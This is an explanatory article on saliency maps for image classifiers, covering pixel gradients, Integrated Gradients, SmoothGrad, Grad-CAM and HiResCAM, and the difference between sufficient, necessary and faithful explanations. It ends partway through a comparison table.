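# Saliency Maps and Peripheral Vision as Ways to Explain Which Parts of an Image a Neural Network Relies On

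## What it means for a network to rely on part of an image

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an image by how much it mattered to a neural network's output. Researchers make these maps to find out why a network labelled a photograph "zebra" or a brain scan "haemorrhage", because the network returns only the label and some numbers. Other methods select a set of regions instead, by hiding and revealing parts of the image and recording how the output changes. Still others imitate the human eye by keeping a few places sharp and blurring the rest. All of these methods try to find the parts of an image that the network relies on, but "relies on" can have several meanings, and in practice a region can fit one of them without fitting the others.

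### Classifiers, class scores and gradients

An image classifier assigns an image, stored as a grid of numbers for the colour of each pixel, to one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the constants in those steps, called weights, until the network's outputs mostly match the labels on a set of examples. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images.

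For every class the network computes a number, the class score (also called a logit), and the class with the highest score becomes the answer. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If S_c is the score of class c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_n)).

Explanations usually start from the score for a class rather than its probability. The probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has dropped, even though there is no more evidence of a dog than before. Simonyan and colleagues encountered this problem when they generated artificial images to represent a class.

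Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which are built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and produces a response at each position, with larger responses where the local pattern fits the filter. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues) reports that in VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, lower layers had edge-like responses and higher layers had feature maps that responded to heads, text and vehicles. Feature maps also roughly preserve location, since a response in the top left of the map comes from the top left of the image. Grad-CAM, a popular method for making coarse saliency maps, depends on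 this property.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of the other patches' lists, so information can travel between opposite corners of the image in one layer, whereas a convolutional filter combines only nearby values. The transformer still outputs class scores, so one can ask the same questions about which parts of the image it relies on.

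The last concept is the gradient, which is how fast the class score changes when an input value changes slightly. If raising one pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. Simonyan and colleagues start from an imaginary classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, S_c(I) = w·I + b. There the gradient at each pixel is just that pixel's weight, and it is the same for every image. A real network is far from a weighted sum, but close to a particular image I₀ a weighted sum still approximates it:

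S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀.

The approximation holds for small changes around that one image, but it may not hold for a large change such as blacking out a face. Gradients are attractive because they take little compute. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. It also computes gradients for internal values, including the entries of a feature map.

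### Two things called saliency maps

The term "saliency map" is older than its use for explaining networks. In vision science, it means a map of how much each place in a scene stands out, and so of where people are likely to look. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) presents the best-known model, which builds on an earlier proposal by Koch and Ullman. The model computes 42 maps of local contrast (6 for intensity, 12 for colour, 24 for orientation), each recording how far a place differs from its surroundings, and merges them into one. Attention goes to the highest point of the merged map, which the model then temporarily suppresses so that attention can move to the next highest. In one photograph, attention went first to an orange telephone box. The model has no classes and no classifier. Itti and colleagues call the 42 maps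 "feature maps", a term also used for convolutional networks, but they wrote the formulas by hand, whereas a convolutional network learns its filters from data.

Most later gaze models learn from eye-tracking records. He and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to take a network already trained to recognise objects and train it further to predict where people looked. These models predict gaze better than the hand-built ones on natural photographs, but worse on artificial displays in which a single odd item pops out. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, note that on several benchmarks the best models now match or exceed the standard estimate of how well some people's gaze predicts another person's. They take this as a sign that the estimate was too low, and with a better one they find plenty of room for improvement. On paintings, models clearly predict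 gaze less well than other people's gaze does, even without that correction. In *AVAtt* (2026), an eye-tracking benchmark, the best model scored 1.27 on a standard measure of how high a map's values are at the places where people looked, while a map made from other viewers' gaze scored 1.58.

Simonyan and colleagues used "saliency map" for an explanation of a network rather than a prediction of gaze. Their "class saliency map" ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on one network's score for one class. The map for the same image may differ between classes or networks. Researchers can check a gaze prediction against eye-tracking data, but they cannot check an explanation this way, because the network may use something that no person would look at. Work on explaining networks uses "saliency map" in this explanatory sense.

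Foveated methods imitate the uneven resolution of the human eye. The fovea is the small central part of the retina that serves the point a person is looking at, and the periphery is everything around it. According to the review *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, the fovea takes up 1% or less of the retina's surface but accounts for half of the visual cortex. Away from the fovea, vision is less sharp and less sensitive to contrast, and objects are harder to recognise when others are close by, an effect called crowding. People make up for this by moving their eyes, and each point where the gaze rests is called a fixation. Foveation renders a picture sharp around a chosen fixation and blurred elsewhere. This is a simplification, because peripheral vision is "not merely a blurry version of foveal vision", as Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020) write in *A review of interactions between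 peripheral and foveal vision*.

### Sensitivity, sufficiency and necessity

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". Someone who asks whether it relied on the region around the dog's face may be asking about sensitivity, which is whether a small change to the face would change the class score. The gradient measures this. They may instead be asking about sufficiency, which is whether the face alone would preserve the output, or necessity, which is whether the output would fall if only the face were removed. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) uses "sensitivity" more loosely, applying it to covering patches of an image with a grey square. Reserving the word for small changes is more useful, because a network with ample evidence for a class may not react when the face fades slightly but may still change its answer when the face is gone.

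Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, give sufficiency and necessity exact form. Let f(x) be the model's output for the image x. Let f_S(x) be its average output when the pixels in a set S keep their values and random draws from some reference distribution replace all the others. Then, for a small tolerance ε:

- S is sufficient if f_S(x) lies within ε of f(x).
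- S is necessary if the output with S removed lies within ε of the output with everything removed.

Under their strict definition, S is necessary only if removing it leaves the model no better off than having no image at all. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, require only that masking the set change the winning class. In looser usage, any clear drop in the output counts. A claim that a region "was necessary" therefore means little unless the reader knows how large a drop its author required.

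The parts of an image that are sufficient for a network's classification can differ from the parts that are necessary for it. Bharti and colleagues searched for small sufficient sets and small necessary sets in brain CT images, using a network that detects haemorrhages. In the scans they display, the sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages and never all of them, while the necessary sets covered at least part of every one. This makes sense if a single haemorrhage is enough for the network to classify the scan as positive. Removing that haemorrhage then has little effect, because the others still support the classification. In the terms of *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026), each such haemorrhage would be sufficient but unnecessary. Conversely, if a network classified an image as a bicycle only when a wheel and a frame were both visible, the wheel would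 be necessary but insufficient.

A region that is sufficient by itself for a classification can stop being sufficient when more of the image is restored. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug that a network classified as "ladybug" with the rest masked. Restoring at most 20 more pixels changed the classification to "eft", a young newt, but the network classified the complete photograph as "ladybug". A sufficient set therefore describes how the network behaves when the rest of the image is missing, and it is risky to infer more from it.

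The answers also depend on the replacement value, which is whatever fills the removed region. In a second experiment, Bharti and colleagues found that the mouth was sufficient for a classifier to detect a smile. To test whether it was necessary, they had a generative model fill in the face from everything except the mouth. The filled-in faces were still smiling, presumably because the eyes and dimples indicated a smile, and the classifier still labeled them as smiling. Covering the mouth with a black rectangle might well have given a different result.

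### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can look right without being right about the network, whichever of these questions it addresses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The paper is about language models, but the same distinction applies to images.

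A network may rely on a different part of an image than a person would expect. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes classifiers trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark added to varying shares of the training images. In the extreme case, the classifier learned only the watermark. It classified every watermarked test image correctly but only about half of the clean ones, because it called every clean image a horse. When this classifier labels a watermarked photograph of a zebra "zebra", a faithful saliency map highlights the watermark, even though that looks like a malfunction. A map that highlights the stripes would be false, although almost anyone would accept it.

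Networks can learn to rely on incidental features without anyone intending it. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) pasted random strings of characters onto 998 images and checked which class scores responded in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. Latin letters mostly affected classes where text is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a stronger effect, and the classes they affected included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", probably because the training data include photographs with Chinese watermarks. In the "carton" photographs, these watermarks are generally in the middle of the picture, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). A bright patch in the centre of a coarse saliency map is therefore equally consistent with a network that recognises boxes and one that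 recognises the writing across them. Most viewers would probably assume the box, so a map that correctly shows where the network relies on the image could still mislead them about what it relies on there.

Asking people whether a map looks good therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this, since someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would catch more errors, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. The degree is hard to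 measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks or models.

### A classifier with four regions

With a real network there is seldom an independent record of what it used. A made-up classifier small enough to write on one line avoids that difficulty. Its image has four regions, A, B, C and D, and each has a visibility between 0 (completely hidden) and 1 (completely visible). The class score is

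S = min(1, A + B) + 0.5C.

With all four regions fully visible, A + B comes to 2, the minimum caps it at 1, and C adds 0.5, so the score is 1.5. A and B are redundant because once either is fully visible, the other adds nothing, much like a second bleed in the brain scan. C contributes separately. D does not appear in the formula, so the classifier ignores it. Explanation methods will still give different answers about which regions matter, even though we know exactly how this classifier works.

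## Making a map from pixel gradients

The simplest saliency map for an image classifier is a picture of its gradients. Simonyan and colleagues make one as follows:

1. Choose a class, usually the one the network ranked first, and take its class score before the conversion to probabilities.
2. Run the image through the network, then run one backward pass to get the gradient of that score for every pixel in each colour channel (red, green and blue).
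3. Drop the minus signs by taking absolute values, and keep the largest of the three values at each pixel.
4. Display the resulting grid as a picture, with brighter pixels for larger values.

The pixel in row i and column j gets the value M_ij = max over k of |∂S/∂I_ijk|, where k indexes the colour channels.

The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object, and to some extent they do. As a test, they gave the brightest 5% of pixels to a program that segments images by colour, drew a box around the result, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. With five guesses allowed per image, they got 46.4% of the test images wrong. The winning entry got 29.9% wrong, but it had trained on images with the objects marked, while their network had trained only on image labels.

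The map's appearance also depends on choices unrelated to the network. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a dark ball on a light background may have negative gradients where a light ball on a dark background has positive ones. Taking absolute values therefore gave them clearer maps on ImageNet, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map can be almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for example at the 99th percentile.

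### Saturation

The same procedure applies to the four-region classifier, S = min(1, A + B) + 0.5C, whose inputs are visibilities rather than pixels. With every region fully visible, the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5, 0). Lowering A from 1 to 0.99 reduces A + B from 2 to 1.99, but the first term is still capped at 1, so the gradient for A is zero, as it is for B. Lowering C by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.005, so the gradient for C is 0.5.

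This correctly describes the score's sensitivity, but it is not a list of the regions the classifier uses. A and B together supply 1 of the 1.5 points, but the score is saturated (has levelled off) with respect to them, so a small change to them does not affect the score, although a large one would.

Real networks saturate easily because most convolutional networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x is responsible for the whole output. The term min(1, A + B) is the same function with A + B in place of x.

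*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes what may be the same problem in a full-sized network. In a photograph that the network classified as a camera, most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera. To test whether those pixels mattered to the network, the researchers blacked out areas to the left of the camera and above it and computed the gradients again. Most of the high gradients still lay outside the camera, which makes it unlikely that they marked evidence for the label.

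### Gradient times input

A gradient also doesn't account for the size of each input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which helps someone decide where to put the next pound. But if the person has put 100 into the first investment and 1 into the second, the first contributes 105 to the total and the second only 10. Ancona and colleagues call the gradients local attributions and the contributions global attributions.

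Gradient times input, x_i · ∂S/∂x_i, is meant to give the second kind. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a weighted sum, but for a network it uses the slope at the image all the way down to zero, so it goes wrong when the slope changes in between. In the four-region example every input equals 1, so gradient times input is again (0, 0, 0.5, 0), and A and B are still missing.

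Shrikumar and colleagues ran into a similar failure with a network that had to detect whether two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, both occurred in a DNA sequence. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and it found both patterns.

Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values usually produces a sharper map of a photograph, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. An edge in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradients have no edge there. And if black is stored as zero, the product is zero at every black pixel, so a black ball can't show up on the map, however much the network relies on it.

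### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by looking at gradients along the way from a blank image to the real one. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, often a black image, and fades in the image x along a straight line. It averages each pixel's gradient over that path and multiplies the average by how far the pixel moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

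In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of it.

In the four-region example, with the all-zero image as the baseline, every region has visibility α at stage α, so the score is min(1, 2α) + 0.5α. The gradient for A is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where A + B reaches its cap of 1, and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. The same holds for B. The gradient is always 0.5 for C and always 0 for D. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

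These numbers add up to 1.5, which is the score of the full image minus the score of the blank one. This always happens, and the property is called completeness:

IG_1 + IG_2 + … + IG_n = S(x) − S(x′).

The attributions add up to the whole change in the score along the path, a property called completeness. This is because each small step changes the score by the sum, over all the inputs, of each input's gradient times the distance it moved. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, since the program needs more points along the path if the attributions do not add up to roughly the right total.

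These numbers measure neither sufficiency nor necessity. Hiding A alone leaves the score unchanged, and showing A alone gives a score of 1, but Integrated Gradients gives A 0.5 because it splits the credit between A and B. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a starker case, in which the score is the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit and x₂ none, although setting x₂ to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0. So a region can be necessary and still get no credit. A related method from economics averages over every order of switching the inputs on and gives each input one half. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

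Other paths also give the right total. Fading in A first and then B, for example, would give A a credit of 1 and B a credit of 0. But Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values. They argued from properties like this because they could not find an experiment to settle which method was right. When a map looked wrong, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the network, the method or the unnatural images the test had created.

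The choice of baseline also affects the result, as any choice of replacement value does. With a black baseline, for instance, black pixels have the same value in the baseline and the image, so they get a score of zero, as they do with gradient times input.

### Why raw maps look grainy

A map of a real network's gradients is likely to be disappointing at first. The bright pixels may be denser around the object, but they are scattered like static, with dark pixels in between. Bau finds it implausible that those dark pixels are unimportant, since they are probably part of the same shape that the network detected.

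Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the gradient changes sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed one image into a copy with slight random noise. The two ends looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked varied widely. This is unsurprising in a network with ReLUs. As long as the same units stay on, the score is an exact weighted sum of the pixels. When a unit switches on or off, the weights jump, and a large network has many units that a tiny change can switch.

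If the gradient at any single image is partly an accident of which units happen to be on, an average over nearby images should be more informative. That is SmoothGrad:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + e_1) + … + M(x + e_n)],

where M is the ordinary map and each e is a fresh sample of random noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. Across 200 images the results looked more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. The evidence was visual only, and they left open whether the graininess reflects something true about the network. Eight years later it was still open. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad with nearly the same settings and calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

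SmoothGrad does not fix saturation in the four-region example. With noise of 15%, A + B would fall below 1 in only about one sample in a million, so the average gradients for A and B are still practically zero. The noise would have to be much larger to reach the range where A and B affect the output.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classifies SmoothGrad as the gradient of a smoothed model. This description is exact as long as the signs of the gradients are kept, because averaging the gradients of many noisy images gives the same result as averaging the scores of those images and then taking the gradient. SmoothGrad therefore gives an exact gradient map of the smoothed model, not of the network used to classify images.

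### Smoothness and faithfulness

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure how much this substitution costs. They start by measuring graininess. One can break any picture down into waves, with slow waves for broad areas of light and dark and fast ones for fine grain. If S(ω) is the share of the picture's power at frequency ω, the expected frequency is its average frequency:

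EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω.

Grainy maps have a higher expected frequency than smooth ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues compute expected frequency from the ranks of the pixels rather than their raw values, so a few extreme gradients cannot dominate the result.

They then argue that the grain comes from the network. One can also break the score down into waves, this time as a function of pixel values, and abrupt bends in that function show up as high frequencies. They prove that when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as in images, the more high-frequency content the network's function has, the more its gradient map has. ReLUs bend abruptly at zero, so replacing them with a rounded version should produce smoother maps with no averaging afterwards.

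To test this, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how rounded their units were. Each unit applied the formula (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), which approaches an ordinary ReLU as β grows. They used Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) at two image sizes, with ten training runs per dataset. The expected frequency rose with β on every dataset, so networks with sharper units had grainier maps.

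The cost of smoothing a map afterwards is what they call the explanation gap. In its exact form, it is the squared difference between the gradients of the real network and those of the smoothed stand-in, added up over the data. The stand-in is usually only implicit in the method, so they use a proxy, the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient map and the map in question. The results for Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000, were:

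| Method | ReLU network: expected frequency | ReLU network: gap | Rounded network (β = 0.9): expected frequency | Rounded network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad reduced the expected frequency by about a quarter, and all of that reduction counts as gap. Rounding the units reduced it by almost half, with no gap, because the map was still the plain gradient of the network in use. Integrated Gradients left the map as grainy as before.

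However, the rounded network is a different network and may perform worse. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks until they stopped improving, the rounder ones were less accurate. For the main comparison, they stopped training early so that all the networks performed alike, at 60% accuracy on Imagenette, which is low for that dataset. The theory also fits other designs less well. In a vision transformer trained from scratch, the version with ReLUs had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than the version with a smoother unit (0.248), the reverse of the prediction. For networks already trained on ImageNet, SmoothGrad changed much less to begin with, with a gap of 0.017 for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and 0.001 for a transformer.

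There is also reason to doubt that the gap measures faithfulness in the sense that matters to most users. The proxy compares how grainy two maps are and ignores where the bright areas lie, so a map with the right amount of grain would have no gap even if it marked all the wrong places. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, yet it omits regions A and B in the four-region classifier, so a zero gap does not mean that a map shows everything the network uses. The gap is better read as a useful measure of how far a method has smoothed away the network's gradients.

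Another kind of test favors smoothing. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares methods partly by removing the pixels that each map ranks highest and measuring how much of the score remains, so a lower result is better. SmoothGrad's result was 5.17, compared with 5.91 for the plain gradient. It also raised the hit rate, the share of maps whose peak falls on the annotated object, from 56% to 79%. Smoothing seems to have made these maps better guides to which pixels the network needs, although it moved them away from the exact gradient. A sharp map is not necessarily a good guide. Guided Backpropagation, which sharpens maps by discarding negative values during the backward pass, often produces the sharpest maps but fails a basic check with random networks.

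Other researchers change the network instead of the map, which does not help someone who has to explain a network already in use. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, but Mehrpanah and colleagues found the effect negligible. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. This produced sparser maps that held up better when the input was noisy, but it could make them less stable in other respects. Smoothing the feature maps inside the network recovered much of that stability.

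### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that a complete method can leave a user no better off than guessing, even though it accounts for every point of the score. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. The theorem therefore applies to Integrated Gradients and to SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding an input over all possible orders in which the inputs can be added.

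They ask what happens to the output when an input changes within some range around its current value. They need to assume that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, which ReLU networks can easily represent, and that the baseline lies outside that range.

An example with a single pixel, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1, shows the idea of the proof. In one model, the score equals the pixel's value. In a second model, the score climbs to 1.2 when the pixel is at 0.8, then falls back to 1 when the pixel reaches 1. Both scores go from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in both models. But darkening the pixel slightly lowers the score in the first model and raises it in the second. Someone who sees only the attribution has to predict the same effect for both models, and will be wrong about one of them. With many pixels, the score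 can be a sum of such one-pixel functions, and linearity keeps their contributions separate. A pixel with a large, small or negative attribution can therefore either lower or raise the score when it is darkened slightly.

The four-region classifier is a mild example of this. Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to both regions A and C, but fading A slightly doesn't change the score, while fading C lowers it.

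The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that misleading models exist, but a trained network might seldom behave like one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* therefore includes experiments on image classifiers, where all the methods were close to chance at inferring how the model would respond. The same reasoning applies to finding spurious features, such as a watermark, and to recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and is the right tool for a vanishingly small change. It also does not make Integrated Gradients wrong about what the method computes, which is a division of the total change from the baseline.

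A later result concerns rankings instead of amounts. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it puts every pair in order. Equally good models can differ in which of two redundant inputs, like A and B, they rely on more, so a ranking that is faithful to one model will be false for another. A ranking that stays the same across all of these models must be wrong about some of them or leave A and B tied.

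Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simple way around their theorem, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and test the model directly. To learn whether fading A by a tenth would change the score, one fades A by a tenth and runs the classifier. To learn how the score responds over a whole range of changes, one samples many altered images and counts the results, and more samples make the answer more reliable. Each altered image needs its own run of the model, whereas a plain gradient map needs only one backward pass. The approach also requires a definite question at the outset, and saliency maps appeal to people partly because they seem not to need one.

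## Making a coarser map with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids much of the grain of pixel gradients by ending the backward pass at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. The feature maps there are small and respond to whole patterns, so the finished map has a few soft blobs of colour where a pixel-gradient map has scattered dots. The name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, make the map as follows:

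1. Run the image through the network and choose a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Call its feature maps A¹, A², …, Aᴷ, and let Aᵏ_ij be the value of map k in row i and column j.
2. Run the backward pass from the class score S_c to that layer, which gives a gradient ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ_ij for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over its Z cells to get a single weight for that map: α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ_ij.
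4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and turn negative totals into zero: L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k Aᵏ_ij).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image, rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, and lay it over the image as colours.

Suppose one feature map responds to pointed ears, and stronger responses would raise the score for "tiger cat". That feature map gets a large weight, and the places where it responded become bright. The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it needs no more computation than a plain gradient map.

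### Layer, class, clipping and grid

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to the most meaningful patterns while its feature maps still preserve location. In many networks the next layers are fully connected, so each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs and no longer corresponds to a place in the image. When they tried progressively earlier layers of VGG-16, the maps for "tiger cat" located the cat less accurately. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises researchers to choose the layer carefully and report which one they used. It also warns that when a network divides a large tissue slide into pieces and pools the results, the pooling can weaken or distort the gradients on their way back to the feature maps.

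The target can be the score for any class, or any other differentiable number that the network computes from the image. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked it the colour of a fire hydrant. The map highlighted the red lower part of the hydrant for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow".

They also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The map for "boxer" still fell on the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, but it also shows a limit of the display, because step 5 rescales every map to the same range. A class with almost no probability can therefore have a map as bright as that of the most probable class.

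Step 4, the clipping step, discards evidence against the class. A negative total means that stronger responses at that place would lower the score, and Selvaraju and colleagues reason that such places probably belong to other objects. They tested this by drawing boxes around the bright areas and comparing them with the marked objects in ImageNet. The boxes were wrong for 59.65% of images with clipping and 74.98% without it. This is good evidence that clipping helps to find objects, but it doesn't show whether the map is faithful to how the network reached its answer. Evidence against a class can be part of that process. For example, a network may classify an animal as a horse partly because it has no stripes, or be less confident because of a saddle-shaped shadow. Clipping also comes after the addition, so a cell with strong evidence both for and against the class may end up blank. Reversing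 the sign of the gradients before averaging gives a separate map of the evidence against the class, which marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident in that class.

The network's design fixes the size of the grid. The final feature maps of VGG-16 have 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels. The smooth outlines of a finished map come from enlarging this grid, so they don't show where the edges in the picture are. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid is why their maps missed some very thin bicycles.

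To recover detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, which brings out the tiger cat's stripes. But because Guided Backpropagation fails the basic check with random networks, the added detail is less trustworthy than the coarse map.

### When the map adds up to the class score

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed for networks with one particular ending. In these networks, the last convolutional layer leads to global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with the average of its cells. A single linear layer then turns the averages into class scores. If w_k is the weight that connects feature map k to class c, and b is a constant called the bias, the score is

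S_c = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) × Σ_ij Aᵏ_ij.

Raising any one cell of feature map k by a small amount raises the score by w_k/Z times that amount, wherever the cell is. All the gradients within a feature map are therefore equal, and averaging them loses nothing: α_k = w_k/Z. Before clipping, the Grad-CAM map is

L_ij = Σ_k (w_k/Z) × Aᵏ_ij,

and adding up all its cells gives

Σ_ij L_ij = S_c − b.

The values in the map therefore add up to the class score minus its bias, and each value is the exact contribution of its cell. CAM uses w_k as the weight instead of w_k/Z, so its values are Z times larger, but rescaling the map for display removes the difference.

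This is the same property as completeness in Integrated Gradients, with a grid of zeros as the baseline. Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass here because everything after the feature maps is a weighted sum, for which gradient times input is exact. The identity holds for the cells of the feature maps, but not for the pixels. Each cell responds to a large area of the image, often much larger than the square it covers in the finished picture. The identity also fails if any cells are negative, because clipping sets them to zero.

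Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild some networks to use CAM. They replaced the fully connected layers of VGG and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, with average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the networks further. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. They also removed some late convolutional layers to get a finer grid. For GoogLeNet, going from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 cells reduced the share of images with a wrong box from 49.3% to 43.0%, with five guesses allowed per image, but the altered network classified images slightly less accurately.

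Grad-CAM is popular largely because it doesn't require rebuilding the network. But many common networks already end in the layers CAM requires. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among them. For these networks, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same picture at the last convolutional layer, and the identity relating the map to the score holds.

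### When averaging misplaces the evidence

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one feature map with four cells, in rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). If average pooling follows, with a weight of 1 and no bias, the score is 5/4 = 1.25. The gradient of the score with respect to each cell is 0.25, so Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by 0.25, which gives a map with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.75). These values add up to the score, and the brightest cell contributed the most to it.

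Now suppose the rest of the network uses only the top-left cell, so the score is 2. The gradient is 1 in that cell and 0 in the other three, so its average is again 0.25. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map as before, with its peak in the bottom-right cell, even though that cell has no effect on the score.

Draelos and Carin traced this fault to the averaging in step 3 and proposed leaving it out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

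H_ij = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂Aᵏ_ij) × Aᵏ_ij.

The table compares the two methods on the same feature map, with a third case in which the network subtracts the bottom-right cell from the top-left one. It shows all the maps before clipping.

| What the score uses | Score | Gradients | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
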